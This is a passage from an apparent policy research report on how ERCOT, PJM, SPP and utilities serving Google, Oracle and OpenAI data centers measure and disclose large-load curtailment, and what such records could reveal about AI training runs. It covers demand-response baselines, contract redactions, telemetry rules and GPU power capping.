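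In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 158 projects totaling 127,900 MW in the group that the study will evaluate. At most 158 projects can be PCLRs, because only those in this group whose developers chose that status by July 10 are eligible. Another 204 projects, totaling 66,400 MW, had made enough progress to avoid the evaluation. ERCOT had planned to finish the study by April 9, 2027, but according to Utility Dive (2026), its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the commission in August that it would miss that date.

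### Disclosure and curtailment under Senate Bill 6

Senate Bill 6 applies to large customers whether or not they volunteer for a market program. It requires them to disclose other connection requests they have filed in Texas for the same project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). A developer that asks three utilities for 300 MW each but intends to build only one data center adds 900 MW to the queue. The disclosure lets a utility recognize the extra 600 MW as duplicates, but it would not reveal requests filed in other states.

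Customers must also provide information about their on-site backup generation, which could help show whether a site can leave the grid without stopping its computing.

A data center's contract with its utility may soon require it to disclose more about its energy and water use. On November 5, 2026, commission staff proposed a standard agreement for large loads that includes these disclosures and lets ERCOT and commission staff audit them. Comments are due on December 14. Hourly figures could show when a site's pattern of use changed, but monthly or annual totals would add little to what the utility's meter already records.

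A technical survey might give a more direct clue. In Version 2, which an ERCOT working group accepted in December 2025, developers choose a load type from a menu and then describe the load in more detail, including new technologies and large equipment. A developer could write "AI training cluster" there, but ERCOT (2025) designed the survey for engineering studies. The answer would describe the intended equipment but would not track the jobs later run on it.

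Senate Bill 6 also creates a paid service for loads of 75 MW or more, separate from mandatory curtailment. Slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) describe a competitive purchase of reductions for use in an expected emergency, with 24 hours' notice. Customers that already respond to prices or take part in another reliability program can't join. With such long notice, an operator might start moving work elsewhere the evening before. ERCOT would then underestimate the reduction if it used the last few hours before the event as a baseline.

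### The Large Load Curtailment Manager

ERCOT is developing a system called the Large Load Curtailment Manager to tell large loads to reduce their power use when ERCOT expects a shortage. The system sends instructions to customers in particular legal categories based on expected grid conditions, rather than comparing bids as SCED does. When Butler described the plans in June, ERCOT had not decided how far ahead the system would look or what would trigger an instruction.

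The first version covers data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant under Senate Bill 6's rules on net metering. Later versions will add:

- large loads with backup generation for at least 50% of their demand, which ERCOT could curtail with notice before it has to cut off other customers
- voluntary early curtailment loads
- possibly, large loads that affect the stability of the network

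An instruction log from this system would show when ERCOT asked a site to reduce its power use but, without a bid, not how much the operator valued the computing.

ERCOT aimed to release the first version by June 2026 if the necessary market rules passed. It does not appear to have announced a release by early December, so it is uncertain whether the system is in use at the end of the year.

### A data center beside a wind farm

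In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission approved a shared connection for an AI data center next to a wind farm. The final order requires rapid curtailment during grid emergencies and limits the site's participation in demand-response programs, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026). Wilden suggests that other data centers connecting alongside power plants could follow the same template.

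Limiting participation in these programs also limits the data they produce. A site that can't sell its load reduction may never need to submit a reserve offer or agree on a baseline. The utility would still see whether the site left the grid when told to, but there might be no official estimate of how much computing load it cut.

The wind farm also makes the record harder to interpret. Suppose a data center uses a steady 200 MW while the wind farm produces 150 MW. Their shared connection draws 50 MW from the grid. If stronger wind raises the farm's output to 180 MW, the draw falls to 20 MW even though the data center is using as much power as before. Anyone looking for a training run would need separate measurements of the data center and the wind farm.

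### Telemetry from every large computing site

In 2023, Texas lawmakers considered giving ERCOT a much broader power to collect live data. An earlier version of Senate Bill 1929 would have let ERCOT require "telemetry of the facility's real-time electrical load" from computing facilities with large, flexible loads, and decide how large and flexible a load had to be. That version did not limit the requirement to facilities in a demand-response program.

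The enacted law appears narrower. It covers registration of large cryptocurrency mines and does not seem to include the telemetry clause. The earlier version is therefore weak evidence that ERCOT can demand live data from any AI data center it chooses. For now, a site's market participation and its wires company's monitoring are more dependable sources of data.

### What the 2026 audit collected

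Abbott's order covered every data center in the connection process. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. ERCOT divided the work into two parts, described in Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

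One part checks whether projects of 75 MW or more qualify for Batch Zero. ERCOT asks for documents that support the developer's existing claims, such as control of the site. The other part collects information from data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more about electricity and water consumption, on-site power, cooling technology, public subsidies and ownership. Utilities had reported about 157 planned projects between 25 and 75 MW, so the lower threshold covers a substantial group that Batch Zero excludes.

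The second part covers electricity consumption, but only for projects that have not yet connected to the grid, so developers have to answer with forecasts. A developer can say that it expects to use 300 MW, but it has no record of a training run at the site. The audit therefore appears to have collected plans rather than operating data.

Those plans could still help someone interpret telemetry after a site opens. A description of the cooling system might explain why consumption rises on hot afternoons, and a list of generators might explain a drop unrelated to computing. Ownership information is less helpful, since the owner may not be the company training the model.

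ERCOT asked more than 250 questions and had received responses from 95% of projects by December 3, 2026, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present the findings to the commission on December 17. The public will get combined results, plus individual answers from developers that agree to release them.

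ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to release their information, but by December 3 only six had indicated that they were open to it. Seely thought that concern about revealing exact locations was one reason, so ERCOT now plans to ask for the county instead of GPS coordinates. It will not let developers choose which of the requested items to release. ERCOT expects to publish the individual responses in January 2027.

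## What do technology companies' demand-response contracts disclose?

Outside Texas, a data center's promise to cut its consumption is often part of a contract with the local utility, and a state commission has to approve that contract. Google has made such promises to five utilities. The public record shows that Google has agreed to reduce its load on request and that, in Indiana, it loses money if it doesn't. The record omits almost every number, and the public accounts of the contracts include no requirement that Google tell a utility which computing it stopped.

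### From Omaha to a gigawatt

Google first tried this with machine-learning work in a demonstration with the Omaha Public Power District, a publicly owned utility in Nebraska. It reduced the work's power use during three grid events in 2024. Google does not seem to have published the size, dates or length of the reductions. Machine learning includes both training and inference, so the demonstration could have succeeded without affecting a training run.

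In August 2025 Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The news story *Google agrees to curb power use for AI data centers* described them as Google's first formal agreements to curtail machine-learning work temporarily. Google's head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, spoke of the need to "develop capabilities specifically for machine learning workloads", according to Power Magazine's *Google, I&M Strike Landmark Deal to Share Clean Capacity*. Her wording suggests that Google was still building some of those capabilities when it signed.

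The TVA agreement's megawatts, notice period and penalties do not appear to be public. TVA is a federal corporation that sets its own rates, so it does not need a state commission's approval, and there is no case file like the one in Indiana. TVA did not answer a request for further information from the trade publication New Project Media, according to the publication's article *Google to provide demand response services on machine learning*.

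Google announced three more contracts in March 2026, with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, a Michigan utility. In *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Terrell (2026), who heads Google's work on advanced energy, put the total across all five utilities at 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) of demand response. He did not break the total down by utility or site. He said that data centers have limits to their flexibility and that only certain locations will offer it.

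The gigawatt is the amount under contract, and Google could not have delivered all of it when Terrell wrote. The Arkansas site will not start taking service until February 2027, and the Minnesota and Michigan data centers were still proposals. That left Indiana and TVA's service area as the only places where Google might have been able to reduce load on request in 2026.

### The Fort Wayne contract

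I&M connected Google's data center in Fort Wayne in November 2024 and filed the demand-response contract in July 2025. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approved it on April 29, 2026, in its *Order of the Commission* (2026). The contract also lets I&M count generating capacity from clean power plants that Google has under contract, but that part does not depend on how the data center runs.

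Google takes part in two demand-response programs under the contract. The first is a peak-shaving service designed around what the Fort Wayne site can do. I&M has to show PJM, its regional grid operator, that it has enough capacity to meet its customers' peak demand. If Google uses less at the peak, I&M needs less capacity. I&M can call for these reductions at its discretion, within the contract's limits. The second program follows PJM's rules for demand response during grid emergencies.

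The table combines the order with the two trade publications' accounts of I&M's testimony.

| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| Size of the reduction | Confidential, but an expert witness called it a small percentage of the site's load |
| Start | Emergency program when the contract begins; peak-shaving service from a specified PJM delivery year, with a gradual start to compliance |
| Notice | Required, but the length is confidential |
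| Number and length of events | Limited, but the limits are confidential |
| Metering | The order does not describe it |
| Verification | Compliance tests, an annual review and a minimum level of actual reduction, which is confidential |
| Payment | Bill credits based on measured performance; the formula is confidential |
| Penalty | Google repays part of its annual credit; the amount is confidential |
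| Other programs | Google cannot sell the same flexibility through a third party |
| Type of computing to reduce | The order does not specify one |

The expert was Dan Mellinger, an engineer who testified for the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group. He thought the peak-shaving service was stricter than I&M's existing programs, but that its penalty was modest compared with what I&M might have to pay for replacement capacity. I&M replied that PJM does not charge it non-performance penalties for this service. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission found the existing penalty adequate.

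The penalty also makes it harder to infer from a missed event what the computers were doing. If I&M called for a reduction in the last week of an urgent training run, Google could keep the run going and give back part of its credit. I&M would record the same failure if Google had tried to comply and its software had malfunctioned.

### What the missing numbers would tell us

The number of hours matters because Google receives an annual credit but gives up computing only during events. If the credit equaled the price in PJM's capacity auction for 2026–2027, which Power Magazine gives as $329.17 per megawatt-day, Google would earn about $120,000 a year for each megawatt. If I&M could curtail that megawatt for 100 hours a year, Google would be accepting about $1,200 for each megawatt-hour of computing it gave up, or about $6,000 if the limit were 20 hours.

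These sums are only illustrative, because I&M meets its obligation mostly outside that auction and the actual credit may be quite different. With the actual credit and hours, an outsider could estimate how much Google wants to be paid for interrupting its least urgent work. The estimate would not apply to the rest of the site, because Google presumably offered the computing it could most easily delay. A training run with a release date may be in the part it kept out of the contract.

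### What Google says, what it proves and what I&M learns

Terrell says Google can "limit or shift a portion" of the machine-learning work in its data centers. Limiting could mean running chips more slowly, and shifting could mean delaying a job or moving it to another region. I&M's parent company describes this work as non-urgent tasks that Google can do when the grid is under less stress. Neither company says whether the work is training or inference, or whether it belongs to Google or its cloud customers.

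Google probably has to prove only that it reduced its load by the required number of megawatts. The performance terms that the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission describes all concern electrical load, such as the amount Google makes available and the share of it that Google must deliver. If the site were using 300 MW and had to cut 40 MW, Google could pause one 40 MW training job, slow down thousands of chips working on several jobs, or send inference requests to another state. The meter would read 260 MW in each case, and Google would have complied.

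I&M would learn how reliably the site responds and, depending on its metering, how fast. After a few years, it might also learn whether responses are weaker at certain times. If Google began to miss events at a site that had always responded well, that could be a useful clue, though I&M would have to ask Google for the reason. The two companies meet to discuss changes to the program, and Google might explain its methods at those meetings, but the public record does not show whether it does.

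The order does not give the formula for the Fort Wayne baseline, on which the size of the credited reduction depends.

### The dispute over redactions

Mellinger supported the contract but said the redactions prevented meaningful public review. They covered the size of Google's load, the length of the contract, the credits, the details of the demand-response obligations and even the name of the special-purpose company through which Google signed. I&M later released a version with fewer redactions. I&M argued that the regulator, the state's consumer advocate and the Citizens Action Coalition had all received the full contract, so they could judge it without it being made public.

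Mellinger also asked for an anonymized version of the demand-response terms to serve as a model for other large customers. I&M said this was impossible because everyone knew who the customer was. One of Google's vice presidents of engineering signed an affidavit in support of keeping the information confidential.

The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission wrote in its order that general contract terms like these "typically fail to qualify for trade secret protection" and that I&M had not shown how disclosure would cause substantial harm. But it opened a separate proceeding to decide the question and kept the information confidential in the meantime. No ruling in that proceeding appears to be public yet.

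The ruling could matter to anyone studying AI training because "event performance" is among the disputed items. If the regulator releases it in enough detail, outsiders could see when I&M called on the site and how much Google delivered, then compare those dates with model releases or known outages. Annual totals would be much less useful. A report that Google curtailed for 30 hours over eight events, for example, would not show whether it missed a call in a particular month.

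For now, the state will receive something close to annual totals. The consumer advocate asked I&M to report the number of interruptions, the hours and the payments for each event. I&M agreed to provide the number and hours confidentially. The commission ordered I&M to file workpapers supporting its demand-response activity when it asks to recover the cost of the credits from customers. It did not require the yearly public summary that Mellinger had proposed.

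The commission also refused to impose similar terms on other large customers, because the case concerned one utility and one customer. The order therefore does not bind Amazon's New Carlisle campus, another I&M customer.

### Arkansas: a leak without the curtailment terms

Entergy Arkansas filed its contract for Google's West Memphis data center in September 2025. The filing listed the customer as Altitude Capital LLC, a Google subsidiary, and the public copy of the contract was completely redacted, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Arkansas utility seeks approval of 1.4GWh hybrid BESS* (2025). The state commission approved the contract that December, according to an Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article quoted by the sales-information company Autobound (2026).

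Entergy's brochure about the project (2026) has one line on the demand-response arrangement, which describes a program to reduce the data center's power use during peak hours and does not mention computing. Google's statement, carried by Talk Business & Politics, refers to reducing its usage when the grid is constrained. Either description would fit a site that switched to batteries and left its chips running.

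More of the contract became public by accident. An Arkansas resident, Jessica Kivell, obtained documents from the state commission through a public records request, including a confidential summary of the agreement. She gave them to the Democrat-Gazette, which published details on August 31, 2026. Entergy said the commission had released trade secrets in error and asked a federal court to stop further publication. *Judge denies effort to block Arkansas outlets from publishing details* (DeMillo, 2026) reports that the judge refused two days later, and that Entergy then dropped its request for an injunction. Entergy maintains that the contract may be withheld from newspapers but is open to utility regulators.

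The documents show that service to the site will begin in February 2027 and rise to 600 MW by October 2029, according to Axios' *Google will pay $716M for data center power* (2026). At 600 MW, the site could power any of the training runs that EPRI estimated for 2025. But if the power used by the largest runs keeps growing by a factor of 2.2 each year, it will reach about 3,500 MW in 2029, and the West Memphis site could supply only a fraction of that.

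Neither Axios nor DeMillo reports any curtailment terms from the documents. Their accounts mostly cover what Google will pay, which was the main public controversy. The size of the reduction, the notice required and the penalties in Arkansas remain unknown.

### Minnesota: a target with no agreed method

The Minnesota filing is heavily redacted but gives more detail about how a demand-response promise works. Minnesota Power's *Petition for Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026) concerns a proposed Google data center in Hermantown, near Duluth. Google's subsidiary there is Harmony Group LLC. The agreement runs for 15 years after a commissioning period.

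The demand-response commitment grows toward a target, but the petition redacts the starting date, the amount and the deadline. Minnesota Power measures the target in credits from the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the grid operator for much of the central United States. Each credit represents capacity that MISO lets a utility count toward meeting peak demand.

Google can earn the credits through its own demand response or, if Minnesota Power agrees, through an alternative worth the same number of credits. The petition does not name an alternative. A battery might qualify, in which case Google could meet its whole obligation without slowing any computing jobs. The two companies still have to agree on a method.

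If Google's gigawatt total includes Minnesota, some of it is capacity that Google promised before choosing how to provide it. On March 3, 2026, Google and Minnesota Power said they would work together to find ways to use flexible demand, according to Power Magazine's *Google Data Center in Minnesota Would Be Powered by Wind, Energy Storage*. Terrell listed Minnesota Power among the demand-response contracts on March 19, but the utility's petition a week later still left the method open.

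Terrell's description of flexible machine-learning work may not apply equally to every site, either. Minnesota Power says the Hermantown data center will support Google Workspace, Search, YouTube and Maps. These can all use machine learning, but the list doesn't indicate that Google will train large models there.

Minnesota Power will receive other information that could be more useful than a curtailment record. Every year, Google must give the utility a confidential forecast of the site's peak demand in each month of the next five years. Minnesota Power can ask up to three times a year for more detail on near-term consumption, and Google must make reasonable efforts to supply it. Either company can also request quarterly planning meetings.

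Suppose Google forecasts a peak of 150 MW in September and 250 MW in October. The utility would know in advance that something large was due to start, which might be a new building, a new inference service or a training run. Google must provide these forecasts as an ordinary customer, and would have to even if the contract had no demand-response clause.

Bills would show less because, except during commissioning, Google pays for at least 80% of its contracted capacity, adjusted while the site is growing. If the contract were for 400 MW, Google would pay for 320 MW of demand even in a month when its use never exceeded 150 MW. Someone who could see only the demand charge might not notice that most of the computing had stopped.

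The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission listed the agreement as under review after the March filing. The commission notes that state law can protect a customer's load estimates as trade secrets, so approval would not necessarily make the estimates public.

### Michigan: 2.7 gigawatts of mixed resources

In March 2026, DTE filed its contracts for a 1 GW Google data center in Van Buren Township. Google said that 2.7 GW of new solar power, energy storage and flexible demand would serve its Michigan operations, according to Planet Detroit (2026). It is not clear from the announcement how much of the 2.7 GW is flexible demand.

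In a later story, Planet Detroit reported that the project's plans included 1.6 GW of renewable energy and 480 MW of batteries. Subtracting both from 2.7 GW leaves 620 MW as a rough upper estimate of flexible demand. If all 620 MW were flexible, Google would need to be able to shut down more than half of the site, and Michigan would account for most of the company's national total. Part of the 620 MW is therefore probably something else, or the two stories count resources differently.

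The Michigan contracts were examined more publicly than most. Google agreed to a contested case, in which other parties can submit evidence and question witnesses. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal* (2026) argues that the 20-year contracts do too little to keep costs from shifting to households. Her testimony could make more terms public, but her stated concern is who pays for the data center, and a dispute about cost may not address the curtailment rules.

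### Oracle and OpenAI's site in Michigan

DTE has another large AI customer in Saline Township, where Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital plan a 1,383 MW data center. The customer on the contracts is Green Chile Ventures LLC, an Oracle subsidiary. The state approved the contracts in December 2025 on the condition that DTE update its emergency procedures for involuntary outages, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025).

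A utility can carry out an involuntary outage by disconnecting the customer, so the customer does not need software that can pause or move AI work. The utility's record of the disconnection would not show whether the operator had time to save a training run or whether backup generators kept the computers running.

Batteries are the other known source of flexibility for the site. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) refers to separate battery contracts related to the data center. DTE Energy says it will include demand-response programs and battery storage as needed, and that the data-center customer will pay for them. DTE does not say whose consumption those programs would reduce, so it could use the money to pay factories or households to cut their use at peak times while the data center ran as normal.

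Oracle took part with the chipmaker Nvidia, the software company Emerald AI and the local utility, Salt River Project, in a Phoenix trial that reduced an AI data center's power use during a summer peak. Google has at least accompanied its contracts with a public statement that it intends to adjust machine-learning work. The known arrangements for Saline Township could operate without Oracle or OpenAI changing their computing, unless DTE cut off the site's power.

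## How do other US markets measure a data center's curtailment?

ERCOT checks a controllable load against its base point every few minutes. Other US grid operators mostly measure demand response after the event, from meter readings. They either compare the readings with a baseline or check that the customer stayed below a level it had promised. PJM, the largest US market, has long used both methods. The services it has proposed for new data centers depend on fixed levels. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which operates the grid across much of the Great Plains, also uses fixed levels for much of what it offers new data centers.

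### Two ways to prove a reduction

The grid operator needs days or weeks of past consumption data to calculate a baseline, but it only needs data from the event itself to check consumption against a fixed level. If a data center has promised to stay at or below 120 MW during an event, a reading of 115 MW shows that it complied.

PJM still uses one older figure, the peak load contribution, to decide how much a fixed-level customer can sell. It reflects the customer's use at the previous year's system peaks. A site with a contribution of 200 MW and a promised level of 120 MW can sell 80 MW of reductions. For a data center, the contribution can be badly out of date. If the site has grown to 300 MW since last summer, it has to cut 180 MW to comply, more than twice what it sold. If a large job ended a month ago and the site now uses 110 MW, it can comply without cutting anything.

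People have argued about the two methods for at least 15 years. The agenda in FERC's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C.; Supplemental Notice of Staff Technical Conference* (2011) included whether a baseline or the peak load contribution better represents what a customer would have consumed. It also covered the guaranteed load drop, in which the customer promises to cut its load by a set amount. PJM added these reductions back when it calculated the customer's peak for the following year, so part of that peak could be electricity the site never used.

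### What PJM collects

The details below come from PJM documents written between 2011 and 2018. PJM revises its manuals often, so current requirements may differ.

Curtailment service providers enroll customers in PJM's programs and submit data for them. Under a 2013 draft of PJM's *Manual 11*, a provider must have an agreement with the customer, and it registers each location by its utility account number. A location can be registered for several markets, such as energy, capacity and reserves, so one data center may have several registrations.

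PJM (2011) also required certification of the baseline for new registrations in its energy market. The provider had to submit enough hourly readings to calculate a baseline for each of 30 test days. Each baseline uses data from at least five earlier days, so if the test days were consecutive weekdays, PJM would receive about seven weeks of data before the site had curtailed any load.

Some providers have found interval data hard to get. One, CPower, filed a complaint about PJM's requirement in 2023. In a July order, FERC (2026) noted its earlier finding that CPower had not supported its claim that it could not get the readings. A large data center is unlikely to have this problem, because its utility almost certainly bills it from an interval meter.

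According to an old PJM slide deck, the provider had 45 days after an event to submit each customer's compliance data. PJM might therefore learn of a data center's response several weeks later than ERCOT would.

Hourly readings also give less detail about the response than 15-minute readings do, so a site that reduced its load slowly could look the same as one that missed its target.

### A worked baseline

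PJM's standard weekday formula averages load on the four highest-load days of the five most recent weekdays in the 45 days before the event (PJM, 2013). PJM then adjusts the result up or down based on the site's consumption shortly before the event.

Take a data center whose consumption is flat within each day. On the last five weekdays it used 180, 200, 210, 190 and 220 MW. The formula drops the 180 and averages the rest:

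(200 + 210 + 190 + 220) ÷ 4 = 205 MW

Suppose PJM calls an event for 1:00 p.m. and the adjustment uses the hours from 9:00 a.m. to noon. The site draws 215 MW in those hours, 10 MW above the baseline, so the adjusted baseline is 215 MW. If the meter reads 150 MW during the event, the site earns credit for 65 MW.

Now suppose that 100 MW of the site's load is a training run that finishes just after noon, so consumption falls to 115 MW. The operator ignores PJM's request, but the adjusted baseline is still 215 MW, so the site earns credit for a 100 MW reduction. The table shows how the result depends on timing.

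| What happens at the site | Adjusted baseline | Reading during event | Credit | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run continues and the operator cuts 65 MW | 215 MW | 150 MW | 65 MW | 65 MW |
| The run ends at 8:00 a.m. and the operator does nothing | 115 MW | 115 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| The run ends just after noon and the operator does nothing | 215 MW | 115 MW | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| The run ends just after noon and the operator cuts 65 MW | 215 MW | 50 MW | 165 MW | 65 MW |
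| Another 100 MW run starts just after noon and the operator cuts 65 MW | 215 MW | 250 MW | 0 MW | 65 MW |

In the last case, the operator would earn nothing despite doing what PJM asked. In the third, PJM's records would show a 100 MW response at the right time, and an analyst might conclude that the operator had interrupted a training run for the grid, even though the run had finished on its own.

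### Why computing is hard to baseline

A data center's baseline should usually be easy to estimate. At a FERC conference in October, a PJM official described data centers' energy use as nearly constant, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). An average of recent days predicts a constant load very well.

This baseline is inaccurate when a big job starts, or when one ends and the operator has nothing to replace it with. If our site used 215 MW for three days and 115 MW for the next two, the highest four days average 190 MW, although the site never ran at that level. The morning adjustment would correct this by subtracting 75 MW, but only if the site was already at 115 MW during the adjustment hours.

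An adjustment closer to the event would catch more of these changes. PJM once used consumption in the hour before an event as the baseline for emergency energy payments. In our example, the baseline would have been about 115 MW, so the site would have earned no credit for its finished run. But PJM (2016) called the method "not very accurate or flexible" after using it during the polar vortex, a spell of extreme cold, and proposed replacing it with the standard adjusted baseline.

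A late adjustment also reduces the credit for customers that prepare. Suppose PJM gives notice at 11:00 a.m. and the operator immediately stops 60 MW of work to save its progress. The average for 9:00 to noon falls by 20 MW, which lowers the baseline to 195 MW. A reading of 150 MW then earns 45 MW of credit instead of 65. If PJM used only the hour before the event, the baseline would fall by the full 60 MW. An operator could also raise its baseline by running extra work during the adjustment hours.

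One provision in PJM's rules could help distinguish a drop in load caused by a finished job from a demand response. PJM (2018) requires participants in its economic program, which pays for reductions when prices are high, to report any change in operations that would alter more than half the hours in their baseline. A 100 MW training run starting at a half-empty 200 MW site would alter all of them. Read literally, the rule would require the participant to report this change, though the report might include only the rise in consumption.

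The same program also accepts the output of a customer's own generators as proof. If a data center claims 65 MW this way, PJM learns that generators supplied the power, which it could not learn from a baseline for the site's net consumption.

On-site generators can also make a data center appear to have responded to a demand response event when it did not. In the July 2026 disturbance in Northern Virginia, nearly 3,900 MW of data centers unexpectedly switched to their own generators, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). If PJM had called an event an hour later, the switch would have counted as demand response when measured against baselines taken from that morning.

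### What federal regulators asked for in 2026

The United States has no single federal rule on how large loads must connect or report their consumption. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy proposed that FERC standardize the procedures. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that the orders do not impose a national tariff (a tariff sets a grid operator's prices and terms). Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* explains that they also place no requirements on utilities outside these regions. This excludes the Tennessee Valley Authority, one of Google's partners.

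The order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), lists data that PJM's tariff does not require for large loads. FERC suggested defining these as new commercial or industrial sites that use at least 50 MW, connect at more than 69 kilovolts and do not share a connection with a power plant. It was concerned that the tariff lacked requirements for:

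- hourly forecasts of consumption
- telemetry, and a way for PJM to communicate with the customer
- equipment to monitor changes too fast for conventional systems, such as phasor measurement units, which sample voltage and current many times a second
- equipment that lets PJM disconnect the load remotely
- limits on how fast consumption can change, and rules for staying connected during voltage disturbances

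If PJM adopted all of these, its records would resemble ERCOT's but go further in one respect, because phasor measurement units could record the drops in power use that last a few seconds during training, which are far too short for hourly meters. The forecasts would be less direct evidence because they would come from the transmission customer, which is often the utility serving the data center and may not know what computing the data center has planned.

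According to RMI, an energy research group, FERC ordered agreements that cover telemetry and remote disconnection. But FERC's findings are preliminary, and PJM could defend its tariff, which lacks these terms, or propose terms of its own.

### Fixed limits for new loads in PJM

In August, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve a registry of large loads and an interim service for those without enough new generation to match their demand. These customers could connect sooner if they agreed to curtail ahead of grid emergencies. On October 9, FERC rejected the curtailment plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

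The surviving registry covers facilities of 50 MW or more and records each one's location, capacity supply and schedule for increasing its load, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. It should show PJM when a site will be big enough for a major training run, much as a commissioning plan would in Texas.

PJM filed a broader proposal on November 16, the deadline FERC (2026) set when it gave PJM 90 more days. The registry would set a "baseline" for each site's current service, and PJM would study any request to exceed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. This baseline is a limit on service, unlike the estimates of normal consumption used in demand response. A data center would have to apply for another 100 MW of service, but not to start a 100 MW training run within its existing service.

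The proposal includes three new services for customers that can limit their use of the grid. One is temporary and applies while the grid is being upgraded. The other two, one firm and one non-firm, let a customer draw up to a contracted number of megawatts. FERC has required customers on these services to have controls that keep consumption within the approved level, so PJM can check compliance without a baseline.

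Customers on the new services would have to show that they can reduce consumption within five minutes of an instruction, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Hourly readings can't confirm a five-minute response, so PJM would need much finer data. A first failure to curtail would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. These penalties are a far stronger incentive to curtail than the partial loss of an annual credit in Google's Fort Wayne contract. An operator would have good reason to stop even an important training run, so PJM could infer little about how urgent a site's work was from the fact that it kept to its limit.

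The proposal would also cap the on-site generation that customers could subtract from their grid usage at 50 MW, with some exemptions. A site that used 300 MW and generated 200 MW would count as 250 MW instead of 100 MW. To apply the cap, PJM or the utility would need to know the site's total consumption. For data centers that share a connection with a power plant, FERC's December 2025 order already called for separate metering under two of the new services, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

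PJM has asked for several of these changes to take effect on March 16, 2027. FERC has not yet ruled on them.

### The Southwest Power Pool's conditional service

SPP was ahead of PJM. In January 2026, FERC (2026) accepted SPP's study process for "high-impact large loads", which are sites of at least 50 MW, or at least 10 MW if they connect at 69 kilovolts or less. SPP says these sites must register in its market, go through one of its study processes and follow its rules for staying connected during disturbances. The studies cover how the load behaves immediately after a fault, which requires a technical model of the site but no information about its computing jobs.

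In early June FERC approved a conditional service called CHILLS for these loads. A data center that agrees to curtailment during grid emergencies can use spare transmission capacity for up to seven years while it waits for firm service, Utility Dive reports. SPP can also curtail the data center under "other unforeseen conditions," according to Energy Central.

Like ERCOT's PCLR, the conditional service can apply to part of a site, since SPP's draft tariff language defined the conditional load as a portion of a high-impact large load (SPP, 2025). Suppose a 300 MW data center has 100 MW of firm service and 200 MW of conditional service. If SPP curtailed the whole conditional portion, it could check that the site stayed at or below 100 MW. If the site was already using only 90 MW, a log of successful curtailments would include the event even though the site hadn't reduced its load.

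SPP has since proposed another service, for loads that respond to price. Holland & Knight describe it as non-firm, lasting one to ten years, and available only where the grid needs no new upgrades. SPP would dispatch these loads to zero whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour. By the earlier estimate of 1.26 kilowatts per H100, electricity at that price costs about 3 cents per chip-hour, so most AI developers would prefer to keep running. But the tariff sets the shutdown price and operators could not change it, so a shutdown, unlike a bid in ERCOT, would not indicate what the computing was worth to its operator.

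## What does a curtailment show about the computing inside?

A curtailment alone shows how far and how quickly a data center's grid power fell, but not what happened to the computing, because the operator usually chooses how to comply. Trials in Phoenix and London showed that small AI clusters can follow a utility's instructions closely. In both trials, software on the data center's side chose which jobs to slow down, and the grid side only had to request a percentage cut in power.

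### How a data center lowers its computing power

The quickest method is to cap the power of each GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The operator sets a limit in watts, and the chip lowers its clock speed to stay under it. In *GridPilot* (2026), a test on three GPUs, power reached its new target 97.2 milliseconds after the grid signal. A large site would probably take longer because the command has to reach thousands of chips. The jobs keep running at a lower speed, so site power drops smoothly to a new level and rises again as soon as the operator lifts the cap.

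Power caps are harder to apply to a large training run, whose chips work in step, because one slow chip delays all the others. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles this at a 150 MW data center with 83,000 GPUs. When a piece of power equipment nears its limit, Meta simultaneously lowers the caps on all the chips supplied by that equipment.

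The amount of work lost depends on the job. For *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) carried out 131 training runs under different power caps, each on up to 32 GPUs. For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost. The ratio was above 1 for every job, so speed always fell less than power. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, and 2.10 for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. At those ratios, a 30% power cut would slow the dense models' training by about 24% and the mixture-of-experts fine-tuning by about 14%. They differ because a capped chip computes more slowly but reads its memory almost as fast as before, so jobs that spend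 more time waiting for memory lose less speed.

Slower clocks can reduce power only up to a point. *PowerSlider* (2026) simulated lowering an inference cluster's power limit by up to 60%. At busy times, slower clocks could not achieve the deepest cuts, so the system had to consolidate its work.

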